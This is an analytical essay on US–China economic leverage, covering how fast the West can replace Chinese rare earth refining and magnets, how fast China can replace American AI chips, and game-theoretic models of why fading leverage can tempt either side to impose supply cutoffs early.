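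China's 2010 rare earth embargo may have partly succeeded. Vekasi counts it as a failure because China did not win the islands and drove Japan to other suppliers. Yet Japan released Captain Zhan on 24 September, days after news of the embargo broke. If Beijing wanted only his release, it succeeded in 17 days, and no mine in Australia could have helped Japan in that time. But China had also suspended high-level contacts and detained four Japanese employees of a construction company, and the prosecutors who freed Zhan cited relations with China without mentioning rare earths.

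## How fast each side can replace the other's supplies

Within weeks of the Busan truce, The Wire China reported that both governments were hurrying to reduce their dependence on each other. The United States and its allies have to rebuild a critical minerals industry that uses decades-old chemistry, and keep it in business when Chinese competitors charge less. China has to catch up with chip technology that its foreign suppliers improve every year.

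### From mine to magnet

Turning rare earth ore into a magnet takes about seven steps. After mining, a mill concentrates the rare earth minerals, a chemical plant removes most of the impurities, and a refinery produces oxides. The oxides are then made into metal, which another plant melts with iron and boron to make an alloy. Finally, a magnet factory grinds the alloy to powder, presses it in a magnetic field, bakes it and cuts it to shape.

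Outside China, rare earth capacity shrinks at each step from mine to magnet. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that existing mines outside China, including planned expansions, would supply about half of what manufacturers there will need in 2035, existing refineries a quarter, and existing magnet plants well below a fifth. New projects would add a lot of capacity but leave the same imbalance. If companies completed everything they had announced by early 2026, capacity outside China in 2035 would be a little over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year at the mines, under 40,000 at the refineries and about 18,000 at the plants that make metal, alloy and magnets. Nearly two-thirds of the ore would still have to go to China to be made into magnets.

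Magnet making is the slowest step to replace, followed closely by metal making. Few firms outside China build the casting machines, electrolysis cells and presses, and delivery can take several years. Carmakers then have to test each new magnet in each motor.

MP Materials, which runs America's main rare earth mine at Mountain Pass in California, refines far more rare earth than its first factory was designed to make into magnets. *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the company refined 1,018 tonnes of NdPr, the neodymium-praseodymium mix used in magnets, in the third quarter of 2026. Rare earths make up about 30 percent of a magnet's weight, so a year at that rate would supply roughly 10,000 tonnes of magnets. MP designed the factory, Independence in Texas, to start at about 1,000 tonnes a year. It planned to ship its first saleable magnets to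 General Motors in the last quarter of 2026 and to begin deliveries to Apple in 2027. Its much larger second factory, called 10X, should start in late 2028.

### Two companies carry most of the load

MP Materials' quarterly output of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) rose 41 percent in a year. For part of the quarter, its refinery produced more than 450 tonnes a month, an annual rate of more than 5,400 tonnes against a design capacity of about 6,000. MP began separating NdPr in 2023, so a company that already had a mine, a site and permits has needed three years to come near full output. It used to sell much of its concentrate to a Chinese refiner, but MP Materials (2026) reported no concentrate sales for the first quarter of 2026, down from $30 million a year earlier.

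Lynas produces about twice as much. International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (2026) gives its NdPr output for the September quarter as 2,082 tonnes. Together the two companies produce oxide at a rate of about 12,400 tonnes a year, which contains roughly 10,500 tonnes of metal. That is a little over a quarter of the refining capacity that the IEA expects outside China by 2035 if every project succeeds.

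Supply outside China depends so heavily on two companies that closing one plant matters. Poor-quality ore concentrate disrupted processing in the June quarter at Lynas, the largest refiner outside China. Its Malaysian refinery was due to shut for about a month of maintenance in the December quarter, which would cut Lynas's output that quarter by up to a third. Buyers who switch from Chinese suppliers to Lynas still face a chokepoint of sorts, though a friendlier one.

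China's share of rare earth refining is nonetheless falling. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts it at over 90 percent in 2023 and 85 percent in 2025, and projects 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects stay on schedule. Under the substitution formula used earlier, a buyer that reduced China's share of its own purchases from 90 to 70 percent would cut the extra cost of a Chinese cutoff by more than half.

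### Dysprosium and terbium

Heavy rare earths are slower to replace than light ones, starting with mining, because few mines outside China and Myanmar produce ore with much heavy material. The ore at Mountain Pass contains almost entirely light rare earths. The best heavy ores are clays, from which miners wash out the metals with chemicals, a technique the IEA lists among the skills that are scarce outside China. Myanmar mined 22,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and most of its output goes to Chinese refineries.

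Separation is harder too. A refinery mixes the dissolved metals with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour, and repeats this in a long row of tanks. If each tank doubles the ratio between two elements, it takes ten tanks to go from equal amounts to about 1,000 to 1. If each multiplies it by only 1.5, it takes 17. A real plant needs many more, because it also has to avoid discarding good material. Each tank feeds the next, which helps explain why Michael Rosenthal, MP's chief operating officer, warned that a minor disruption can have effects lasting weeks.

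MP Materials had its first heavy rare-earth circuits running by early November 2026 and expected to produce dysprosium and terbium at commercial scale before the end of the year. A year earlier, MP Materials (2025) had planned to commission them in mid-2026, so the project is at most a few months late. The company designed the plant to produce about 200 tonnes of the two elements a year, mostly for its own magnets. It expects to produce its first samarium and gadolinium in the first half of 2028. Samarium matters to the armed forces because samarium-cobalt magnets withstand the heat inside missiles.

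Australian producers are moving at about the same pace. Lynas is expanding its small dysprosium output in Malaysia, but the project is over budget (Gao, 2026, *Lynas says Malaysia heavy rare earth project has gone over budget*). Iluka, a mineral sands company, announced its first commercial-scale dysprosium and terbium in October. Its main refinery, at Eneabba in Western Australia, was 65 percent complete (International Business Times, 2026, *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones*), so steady production is still some way off.

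Reducing demand may be quicker than expanding refining. After 2010, Japan worked with its manufacturers to cut total rare earth demand to 30 percent below its 2010 level. Magnet makers can also use less dysprosium in each magnet by applying it only near the grain surfaces, where it is most effective, but most of the machines for this are Chinese.

### How a price floor works

A new refinery that works as designed can still go bankrupt if prices fall before it has repaid its loans, so lenders may refuse to finance one even while prices are high.

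MP could lose money at a price that lets Chinese refiners break even. *MP Materials Q3 2025 slides* reports that the company sold 525 tonnes of NdPr at $59 a kilogram in the third quarter of 2025, and that its mining and refining business lost $14.5 million before interest, tax and depreciation. That is a loss of about $28 a kilogram, so the running cost was about $87. The same calculation for the third quarter of 2026 gives $92, though that figure includes the cost of products other than NdPr. If MP's cost is $90 and Chinese refiners spend a third less, as the IEA's estimate of running costs implies, they would break even at $60, while MP would lose $30 a kilogram, or $120 million a year on 4,000 tonnes.

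In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to guarantee MP $110 a kilogram for ten years by paying the difference when the market price is lower.

| Market price per kg | Margin without the floor | Government pays | Margin with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$40 | $60 | $20 |
| $60 | −$30 | $50 | $20 |
| $100 | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| $130 | $40 | nothing | $40 |

The government's payment depends on the market price, not on MP's costs, so MP keeps any savings from running the refinery more efficiently. Once the 10X factory is running, the Pentagon takes 30 percent of the excess when the price rises above $110.

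MP has already received much of the benefit of the price floor. In the first quarter of 2026 it received $42 million under the agreement, or 59 cents for each dollar of its $71 million in NdPr sales to customers. By the autumn the market price had risen to about $100 a kilogram. For the last quarter of the year MP expected roughly $8 a kilogram from the government, slightly less than the $10 in the table because of the mix of products it sells. At a market price of $60, the floor would cost taxpayers $200 million a year on 4,000 tonnes.

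A price floor also changes the financial calculation for anyone in Beijing who wants to ruin MP with low prices. Chinese refiners produce many times as much NdPr as MP, so each dollar off the price costs them far more in revenue than it costs the American government. But Chinese magnet makers would gain from cheaper NdPr, and the floor doesn't stop carmakers from buying their magnets. It also doesn't cover dysprosium or terbium. Lynas has protected itself through supply contracts with floor prices, which now cover more than half of its output.

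### Public money, stockpiles and allies

Along with the price floor, the Pentagon bought $400 million of MP's preferred stock and became its largest shareholder, with a stake of about 15 percent. It also promised to ensure buyers for all of the 10X factory's magnets for ten years. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in USA Rare Earth as part of a $1.6 billion package. Johnston lists loans of $150 million for MP's heavy separation plant, $80 million for a recycler in Indiana and $465 million for a Brazilian mine whose clays are rich in dysprosium and terbium.

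The IEA estimates that supplying magnet rare earths to everyone outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, nearly half of it in refining. It compares this with the $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China that full Chinese controls would put at risk. That is the total value of the cars, aircraft and electronics affected, so it greatly overstates the likely loss. But the investment would be worth making even if the loss were a fiftieth of that amount.

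Stockpiles are the cheapest protection and have received less attention than mines. USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) lists planned purchases of up to 300 tonnes of NdPr oxide and 450 tonnes of magnet blocks for the American defence stockpile in the 2025 financial year. The United States imports around 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year from China, so 450 tonnes would supply the whole economy for about three weeks, though it would last the armed forces much longer. The government held no stock of separated heavy rare earths. In February 2026 Donald Trump announced Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve for civilian industry, with a $10 billion loan from the government's export bank.

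The IEA estimates that a one-year stockpile of magnet rare earths and magnets for all countries outside China would have a net running cost of about $200 million. Filling the stockpile is harder than paying for it, because most of the material would have to come from China. MOFCOM's licences specify the buyer and the use, so Beijing can refuse quantities that look like hoarding.

Allies supply most of what the United States lacks. In an October 2025 agreement, the United States and Australia each promised to provide at least $1 billion within six months for Australian and American projects. One of them, a gallium plant in Western Australia with Japanese partners, would produce 100 tonnes a year, about a ninth of world output. In February 2026, Vice President JD Vance proposed a trading bloc with common minimum prices for minerals, which would protect refiners in every member country without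 a separate subsidy for each. Lynas wants to open a magnet processing facility in the United States, according to *Lynas expands global footprint, eyes new rare earths supply deals* (Smith, 2026).

### China's AI chips

China can replace American supplies most easily in chip design. Huawei, the telecoms company, designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and about ten other Chinese firms also sell AI chips. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026.

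| Maker | Share of AI chips shipped in China |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% (678,000 chips) |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

The five Chinese firms in the table have a combined share of 47 percent. With the smaller firms included, the total is consistent with the headline of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Huawei's chairman Eric Xu said in September that Ascend was already outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu may have been right about later months, but IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead until June. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's remark in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the advanced market was zero. New licences can explain part of the difference, and IDC may also count chips that arrived through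 resellers.

Huawei's chip shipments are growing fast but have not yet made up for the drop in Nvidia's. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, a fall of 44 percent. Huawei's shipments rose by about 270,000, from just over 300,000, which replaced at most half of the chips Nvidia no longer shipped.

Huawei's chips are also less powerful than Nvidia's. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) puts the Ascend 910C's performance at 60 to 70 percent of an Nvidia H100's when running language models, and at about a seventh of the newer Nvidia B300's on four-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. These are rough estimates, and the four-bit comparison favors Nvidia because the B300 is designed for that format. Still, if all 572,000 Huawei chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 370,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI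 estimates worldwide.

The smaller designers are much further behind. Hart reports that Biren's revenue grew nearly 2,000 percent to $184 million in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's revenue was about that much every nine hours in early 2025.

### Making chips without EUV

Chinese chip designers depend on SMIC, China's largest foundry, which cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. SMIC prints its finest patterns with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength fourteen times as long. To print lines closer together than that light allows in a single exposure, SMIC uses multiple patterning, which splits one pattern into several and prints them one after another on the same layer.

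Each extra printing pass can introduce errors. If 1 percent of chips fail at each pass, a chip with ten very finely patterned layers has a yield of 90 percent when an EUV machine prints each layer once. With four passes per layer, or 40 in all, the yield falls to 67 percent. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of the Ascend 910C at about 40 percent. Beijing can pay for the waste, but faulty chips also use up wafers and machine time, and SMIC has a limited supply of both.

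Chinese toolmakers already compete well in etching and cleaning equipment, but lithography is the hard part. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Beijing wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about two decades to get from a prototype to machines that chip plants could use every day, though the Chinese team already knows that it can be done and roughly how.

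### Memory and software

High-bandwidth memory may limit Huawei more than processors do. Each Ascend chip needs several stacks of it, and an American rule cut off the South Korean supply in December 2024, after Chinese firms had built up stocks. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use memory it had developed itself. CXMT, China's main maker of working memory chips, planned to start making HBM3 in 2026, four years after SK Hynix did. China has done better with simpler memory. The Wire China reports that sanctions failed to contain Yangtze Memory, a maker of storage chips, and that the AI boom was helping it toward a record share sale.

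Design software is another weak point for China. Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, which leaves the most advanced designs dependent on Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

Customers who switch to Ascend also need their programs to work, so Huawei has opened the code of CANN, its rival to Nvidia's CUDA, for outside programmers to improve. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes the aim as getting Ascend chips to run every AI model. To make up for weaker processors, Huawei also sells systems that link very large numbers of them, which use more electricity for the same work. China can build power plants quickly, so the extra electricity use is less of a problem for it than it would be for an American firm.

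### Buyers under instruction

Beijing restricts which chips Chinese customers can buy. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete. In December it reported that chip plants adding capacity had to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese firms. Analysts expect the shift to domestic chips to continue. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, links the two companies' expected gains to Beijing's push for self-reliance, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports the forecast in its title.

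Like the price floor for MP, these orders guarantee sales for Chinese chip makers while their chips are still worse or more expensive. They cost the state little because the AI developers bear the expense of using slower chips.

The same orders work against Howard Lutnick's hope of getting China "addicted" to American chips. According to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Beijing had already turned to domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200.

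Selling American chips to Chinese companies slows the development of Chinese software but not of Chinese chipmaking. Huawei seems able to sell nearly everything SMIC can make for it, so an imported H200 takes away few of its sales and does not slow SMIC. But CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips, improves when many programmers use it and report problems, and each team that stays on Nvidia's chips reduces that number. If Washington cared only about delaying Chinese independence, it would sell chips and withhold the machines that make them, which is close to its policy since January 2026. Selling the chips also gives Chinese AI developers more computing power now.

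Withholding chips immediately reduces the compute available to Chinese developers, but it also turns them into customers for Huawei. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026.

### Years to independence

| What has to be replaced | Estimate | Source | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hold on American rare earth supply | 18–24 months from October 2025 | Scott Bessent | April–October 2027 |
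| Chinese rare earth refining, to a meaningful degree | At least 5 years | Natalucci and Rebucci | 2031 or later |
| A fifth of China's present refining share | If projects stay on schedule | IEA | 2035 |
| American design software or Dutch EUV machines | 5–10 years | Natalucci and Rebucci | 2031–36 |
| EUV machine that makes working chips | Official target, then insiders' view | Reuters | 2028, then 2030 |

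Natalucci and Rebucci took both of their August 2026 estimates from other analysts' work. They say the rare earth figure holds even with generous investment, and they give no upper limit for it. Bessent's forecast is the outlier, and the projects described above cannot meet it, since MP's large magnet factory will not open until late 2028. A working EUV machine in 2030 would still be consistent with the estimate of 5 to 10 years, because a chip plant needs dozens of reliable machines, and ASML needed years to supply them.

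Governments have usually been too optimistic about their own projects. China's 2015 industrial plan aimed for the country to make 70 percent of the chips it used by 2025, but it fell far short. The Pentagon aimed for a complete supply chain for defence magnets by 2027. The US Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor with no project of its own to promote, was more accurate. It warned in 2010 that rebuilding an American rare earth industry might take up to 15 years, and the industry was still incomplete in 2025.

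American officials have also underestimated China. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first six months, by IDC's count. Some of those probably contained parts that TSMC had made before Washington cut off that supply, and the two figures may count chips differently, but the forecast was still much too low.

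### Can AI research shorten the wait?

So far the evidence that AI can speed up replacement covers design more than manufacturing. In 2024 Materials Nexus, a British company, used AI to find a recipe for a magnet without rare earths and made a sample within three months, far faster than the usual search. In 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described QiMeng, a system that designs processors largely by itself, and compared its best one to an Arm design from 2012. QiMeng is directly relevant to China's dependence on foreign design software, though a 2012 processor is much simpler than an AI chip.

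Neither result speeds up the slowest steps. A new magnet recipe still needs a factory, machines with long delivery times, and a carmaker willing to test it. MP finished qualifying its magnets in 2026 but expects sales to stay modest until the second half of 2027, while customers use up their existing supplies. AI might help keep a separation circuit steady or raise SMIC's yield. Either would be valuable, but nobody has published results from a working plant showing how much time AI saves.

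### Which side escapes first

The United States and its allies will probably replace China's light rare earths before China replaces their advanced chips. They already refine light rare earths in quantity, and the magnet factories under construction should open between 2027 and 2030. China also has to catch up with a product that keeps improving, since Nvidia's best chip in 2031 will be far better than today's, whereas neodymium will not change.

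Even if Huawei's chips improve faster than Nvidia's, catching up could take years. Suppose Huawei's best chip has a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's, and both companies release better chips every two years. If each Huawei improvement is 1.5 times as large as Nvidia's, the gap closes in about ten years. If it is twice as large, that falls to under six. If the two improve equally fast, the gap never closes. Feith expects it to widen through 2027.

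For many purposes, China does not need chips as good as American ones. Its own chips already run trained AI models well enough for ordinary services, and Beijing can order companies to use those chips. China may stop depending on American chips for these services before American carmakers have a second source of dysprosium. But Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for training the most advanced models, and that dependence could easily last into the mid-2030s.

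The forecast for the West is least certain for heavy rare earths. Western producers were only reaching commercial scale at the end of 2026, one of the main projects was over budget, and the price floor that protects MP's neodymium doesn't cover heavy rare earths. By Johnston's figures, the price of dysprosium oxide fell from $410 a kilogram in 2021 to $239 in 2025, even though China tightened its controls in 2025. Those are export prices, available only to buyers with a licence. If Beijing granted licences freely for two or three years, new refineries in Malaysia, Australia and California would have to compete with that price.

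## Why shrinking leverage can tempt a state to act early

Fear of retaliation restrains the United States and China only while each can hurt the other, and both are trying to become less dependent. This can weaken their restraint in two ways. A state that depends less on its rival has less to fear, so it may impose cutoffs it used to avoid. A state whose leverage is shrinking may decide to use it while it still works. If American carmakers could buy all their magnets from factories in Texas, Washington could tighten its chip rules with less worry. Beijing, seeing those factories being built, might prefer a confrontation now to one in 2032.

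Americans who favour new refineries say openly that they expect the United States to have less to fear from China. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China's controls have repeatedly held back American tariffs, sanctions and chip rules, and that independence from Chinese rare earths would leave Washington freer to use them. *Rare earths are China's trump card*, an opinion piece in Gulf Times, applies the same reasoning to Beijing. It argues that China has a strong incentive to keep rare earths flowing as long as it depends on American technology, and that cutting off that technology removes the incentive.

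### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when they could agree on the likely outcome and avoid the losses of war. One reason he gives is that they may not be able to trust each other to keep the agreement. A state that is growing stronger might promise not to demand more later, but nobody can hold it to that promise, and it will want more once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may attack while its chances are still good. The rival fears "the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words, even if it expects no later attack. In his example of the Gulf War, control of much more oil would have given Iraq great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, even though Iraq was never going to invade it.

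Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the change in power has to be. Suppose that war would destroy a fraction *c* of whatever the two states are disputing, and that the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by *r*. If both states are patient, the declining one prefers to fight now when

*r* × (1 − *c*) > *c*

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the rising state's chance of winning has to increase by more than 25 percentage points before its rival has reason to attack early. If war would destroy only a twentieth, an increase of just over 5 points is enough. A supply cutoff destroys far less than a war, so a much smaller shift in leverage could provoke a cutoff.

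The comparison with war is limited because a state that wins a war keeps its winnings, whereas a Chinese ban on magnet sales would make a magnet factory in Texas more profitable. An early cutoff makes strategic sense mainly when it slows the rival's efforts to end its dependence. American limits on chip-making machines do this, and Beijing tried something similar in October 2025 when it restricted refining and magnet technology. According to CSIS, China also stopped skilled citizens from taking their knowledge to foreign projects.

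American officials have made it harder for Beijing to trust a truce. Fishman reports that some of Trump's officials have quoted the former Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to "hide your strength, bide your time" to explain why they are avoiding confrontation. A Chinese official could reasonably take that to mean the truce will end when the American refineries are ready.

### Retaliation that weakens each year

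In the repeated game described earlier, a government with a one-time gain *g* of 4, a yearly loss *l* of 1 and a discount factor *d* of 0.9 holds back, because the feared loss is worth 9. Now suppose that the rival's leverage shrinks by a fraction *f* each year, so that its retaliation hurts less each year too. Let *x* = *d* × (1 − *f*). Then

feared loss = *l* × *x*/(1 − *x*)

If leverage fades by 5 percent a year, *x* is 0.855 and the feared loss is 5.9. If it fades by 20 percent, *x* is 0.72 and the feared loss is 2.6.

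| Leverage lost each year | Feared loss today | In four years | In eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

If leverage shrinks by 20 percent a year, the gain of 4 from a cutoff already exceeds the feared loss, so restraint fails immediately. At 5 percent, restraint lasts about eight years. An immediate cutoff becomes worthwhile above about 11 percent.

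Forecasts of China's leverage fall on both sides of that line. If China's refining share falls as the International Energy Agency projects, the substitution formula with an elasticity of 5 implies that the extra cost of losing Chinese supply will drop from 61 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2035, or about 5 percent a year. According to MiningMX's *West could diversify rare earths away from China within five years* (2026), France's envoy for strategic minerals thinks Western countries could diversify substantially in three to five years. If that means halving China's leverage, the leverage would shrink by 13 to 21 percent a year.

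*The Rare Earth Pause* (Herndon, 2025) wrongly predicted that the one-year truce would be long enough to weaken China's rare earth leverage by November 2026. American officials were still pressing Beijing for deliveries that month. EUISS (2026) expects China's leverage to grow, because American, Japanese and European projects are not on track to replace Chinese supply within a decade. If it does grow, Washington will have more to fear from it each year, and Beijing will have no reason to act early.

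### How foresight brings the breakdown forward

The eight-year figure depends on neither government looking ahead. Suppose both know that Washington will impose a cutoff in year eight. In year seven, Beijing can no longer preserve Washington's restraint by holding back, so it can gain from imposing its own cutoff and lose little. Washington can foresee this and would rather act in year six. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so restraint may never begin if both governments know when it will end.

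In practice, nobody knows the date, and this uncertainty lets restraint last. But even a vague expectation of trouble weakens restraint. If leverage fades by 5 percent a year and a government sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the relationship will collapse regardless of what the government does, the feared loss falls from 5.9 to 3.3, which makes a cutoff today worthwhile. Restraint survives only if the yearly chance of collapse is below about one in sixteen, compared with one in nine when leverage does not fade.

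The model also leaves out other ways to retaliate, which would give each side something to fear even if rare earths stopped being a threat. According to EUISS, China could extend its controls to 11 more materials or draw on a list of over 800 dual-use items. In October 2025 Bessent threatened "brute-force countermeasures" and, according to Fortune (2025), mentioned chip software, aircraft parts, access to American financial markets and the more than 300,000 Chinese students in the United States.

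Leverage may also fade unevenly. Clayton and colleagues describe a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each country that leaves a shared system makes it less useful to the others, so more leave. Their main example is payment systems, where the effect is stronger than it would be for metals. Natalucci and Rebucci think a surprise invention, or faster American progress on rare earths, could unsettle the balance much sooner than the usual forecasts suggest.

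### Why a patient holder saves its leverage

The model's biggest simplification is to assume that leverage fades at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. In reality, a cutoff raises prices and frightens buyers, which gives rivals more reason to find other suppliers. If one cutoff raised the rate at which China's leverage fades from 5 to 20 percent a year, for example, the loss that Washington fears would fall from 5.9 to 2.6, which is less than the 4 it could gain from a cutoff of its own. Even if Beijing won the dispute, it might no longer be able to deter Washington.

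The American response to the 2025 controls shows how using leverage can reduce it. By CSIS's count, the US government has committed more than $7.3 billion in capital to rare earths, over twice what China earned from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Much of that is loans and letters of intent, so some of it may never produce any metal. Still, Gracelin Baskaran, a CSIS analyst, predicts in *China's rare earth clampdown backfired* that China's leverage "will only go down". The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* notes that BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths.

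A short restriction weakens a state's leverage less than a long one. *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (Nguemgaing, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) models a game in which China decides whether to restrict exports and other countries decide whether to invest in their own supply. If China restricts exports for several years, other countries build refineries and Chinese plants lose their customers. If it relents after a few months, prices fall, investors hesitate, and China keeps most of the market.

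Nguemgaing and colleagues say that if the game is played only once, the sole stable outcome is that China keeps exporting and nobody invests. But under the payoffs they assign, China gains by restricting exports when the other players don't invest, so that outcome isn't stable. China holds back only if it expects the others to respond, which they can do only if the game continues. Nguemgaing and colleagues also concede that after one short restriction, buyers may expect another and invest anyway.

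Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that only the United States can keep using its leverage. He calls rare earths a single-use weapon because a new refinery permanently replaces Chinese supply. He says chip leverage renews itself because each generation of chips makes the last one less useful, and sales of old chips pay for the next design. His argument about chips fits those that train the most advanced models well. It is less convincing for the rest of the market, since Chinese firms already supply about half of the AI chips shipped in China.

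A state has less reason to save its leverage if rivals will escape their dependence anyway. Before April 2025, a cutoff could prompt a new American industrial policy. Much of the money for that policy is now committed, so a second cutoff would probably add less new supply than the first. Beijing can still influence the carmakers and magnet buyers who choose between cheap Chinese supply and more expensive alternatives. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant supplier can gain by selling cheaply, because low prices keep customers dependent. Generous licences and low prices may therefore preserve China's position better than only refraining from bans.

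### The two effects of a stockpile

A stockpile can calm a confrontation by giving its owner time. Camba reports that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets. 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, cites estimates that the chip maker TSMC usually has about 30 days of rare earth materials. A company with a year's supply can wait to see whether a late licence is a cutoff or slow paperwork, while one with 30 days has to ask its government for help almost at once. A government that can wait longer is less likely to retaliate by mistake.

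But a stockpile also makes it safer to start a dispute. If leverage fades by 5 percent a year, a three-year stock removes the first three years of retaliation, and the feared loss falls from 5.9 to 3.7. The state would then gain by imposing a cutoff immediately. If retaliation is as brief as it was in 2025, smaller stocks matter just as much, since a one-year stock would fully offset one year of retaliation. Project Vault, the American reserve for civilian industry, could therefore weaken China's threat in a short dispute years before the new refineries do.

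Beijing cannot tell from the size of a US mineral reserve whether Washington wants it for protection or for an attack. Beijing's reason to act is strongest while the reserve is filling, because it can still refuse export licences but its threat to do so is about to weaken. A small stock that grows slowly, or one that carmakers hold for their own use, would probably alarm Beijing less than a large government purchase.

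### Slow and equal escape

In the game, Washington's gain from a chip cutoff depends on how much China needs American chips, and the loss it fears depends on how much American industry needs Chinese minerals. If both dependencies shrink by 5 percent a year, the gain and the feared loss shrink together, and restraint can last indefinitely. If only the American dependency shrinks, the feared loss falls but the gain does not, and restraint ends after about eight years.

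Restraint can fail even when both sides move at the same speed, if that speed is high. At 20 percent a year for each, the feared loss is 2.6 against a gain of 4, so restraint fails on the first day. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. The same total change is therefore safer over twenty years than over two. Monteiro and Debs call large, rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare", and refineries and chip plants take years to build.

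The United States and China are unlikely to end their dependence on each other at the same pace, since the West will probably replace China's light rare earths before China replaces the most advanced American chips. Fearon mentions an old diplomatic remedy called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack. Washington could do something similar by promising to keep buying a fixed share of its magnets from China as American output grows. China would lose leverage more slowly and keep some of its customers.

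### What China did in 2025

China's behaviour in 2025 looks more like that of a state with less to fear from retaliation than one rushing to use fading leverage. Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold* notes that Beijing threatened rare earth controls during the trade war of 2019–20 but never imposed them. In 2025 it imposed them twice. 鉅亨網 reports that Chinese media attributed this boldness to possible breakthroughs in domestic chips and lithography, but that explanation is flattering to China and only a guess. The much higher American tariffs in 2025 may also explain the change, as may the more systematic legal framework for export controls that Beijing had built since the earlier trade war.

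Fading leverage cannot explain the April 2025 controls, because China's hold on refining was close to its peak and most of the American programme did not yet exist. It is a more plausible motive for the October controls, which came three months after the Pentagon's deal with MP Materials. But Beijing suspended the October package within a month and has since extended the suspension. A government trying to use its leverage before losing it would more likely have kept the controls in force.

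*China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), published by the Singapore research school RSIS, argues that Beijing adjusts its controls carefully because overusing them would erode its leverage. China's rare earth exports were 5.7 percent lower in May 2025 than a year earlier and 60.3 percent higher in June, after the US and Chinese governments had talked in London. The paper acknowledges that some of the rebound came from exporters getting used to the new licences.

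Beijing was less careful with American buyers. According to CSIS, China sent the United States 17 tonnes of yttrium between April and December 2025, down from 333 tonnes in the eight months before the controls. In November, after the truce, its magnet shipments to Europe were 60 percent higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11 percent lower. Beijing may have favoured Europe to preserve its leverage there, since European buyers with reliable supplies have less reason to pay for new refineries. Overall, the wish to preserve leverage seems to have influenced Beijing more than the fear of losing it.

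Bessent thought China went too far with its October controls. In The Daily Star's *China made a 'mistake' with rare-earth controls*, he compares them to firing shots in the air when putting the gun on the table would have been enough. He had an obvious interest in playing down China's leverage, but the new American spending supports his point.

### Fishman's advice on sparing use

Fishman wants American officials to decide what a control is for before they impose it. If the aim is to deter an attack on Taiwan, he would make China more dependent on American technology and hold the cutoff in reserve. If the aim is to weaken China's armed forces before a war, he would use the leverage now, because economic attrition does little once fighting starts unless the war is long. The United States cannot use the same chips for both aims. Saving leverage is good advice for deterrence, but chip controls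 mostly aim to slow China down, so that advice does not settle the argument over them.

Fishman also advises Washington to act with its allies, so that customers who want to avoid American pressure have fewer alternatives. In the three years after the G7 countries froze the Russian central bank's reserves, the dollar gained share in international payments, mostly from the euro, pound and yen. He attributes this to holders considering those currencies as risky as the dollar.

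He recommends that America cover its own weak points with spare capacity that can grow quickly in an emergency, instead of replacing everything China makes. China has taken this approach to payments. Its CIPS network has about 1,700 member institutions in more than 120 countries, far fewer than the main international system, but it could keep some renminbi trade going if Washington cut China off from the dollar. Partly replacing Chinese rare earths would cost less than full independence and shift the balance less suddenly.

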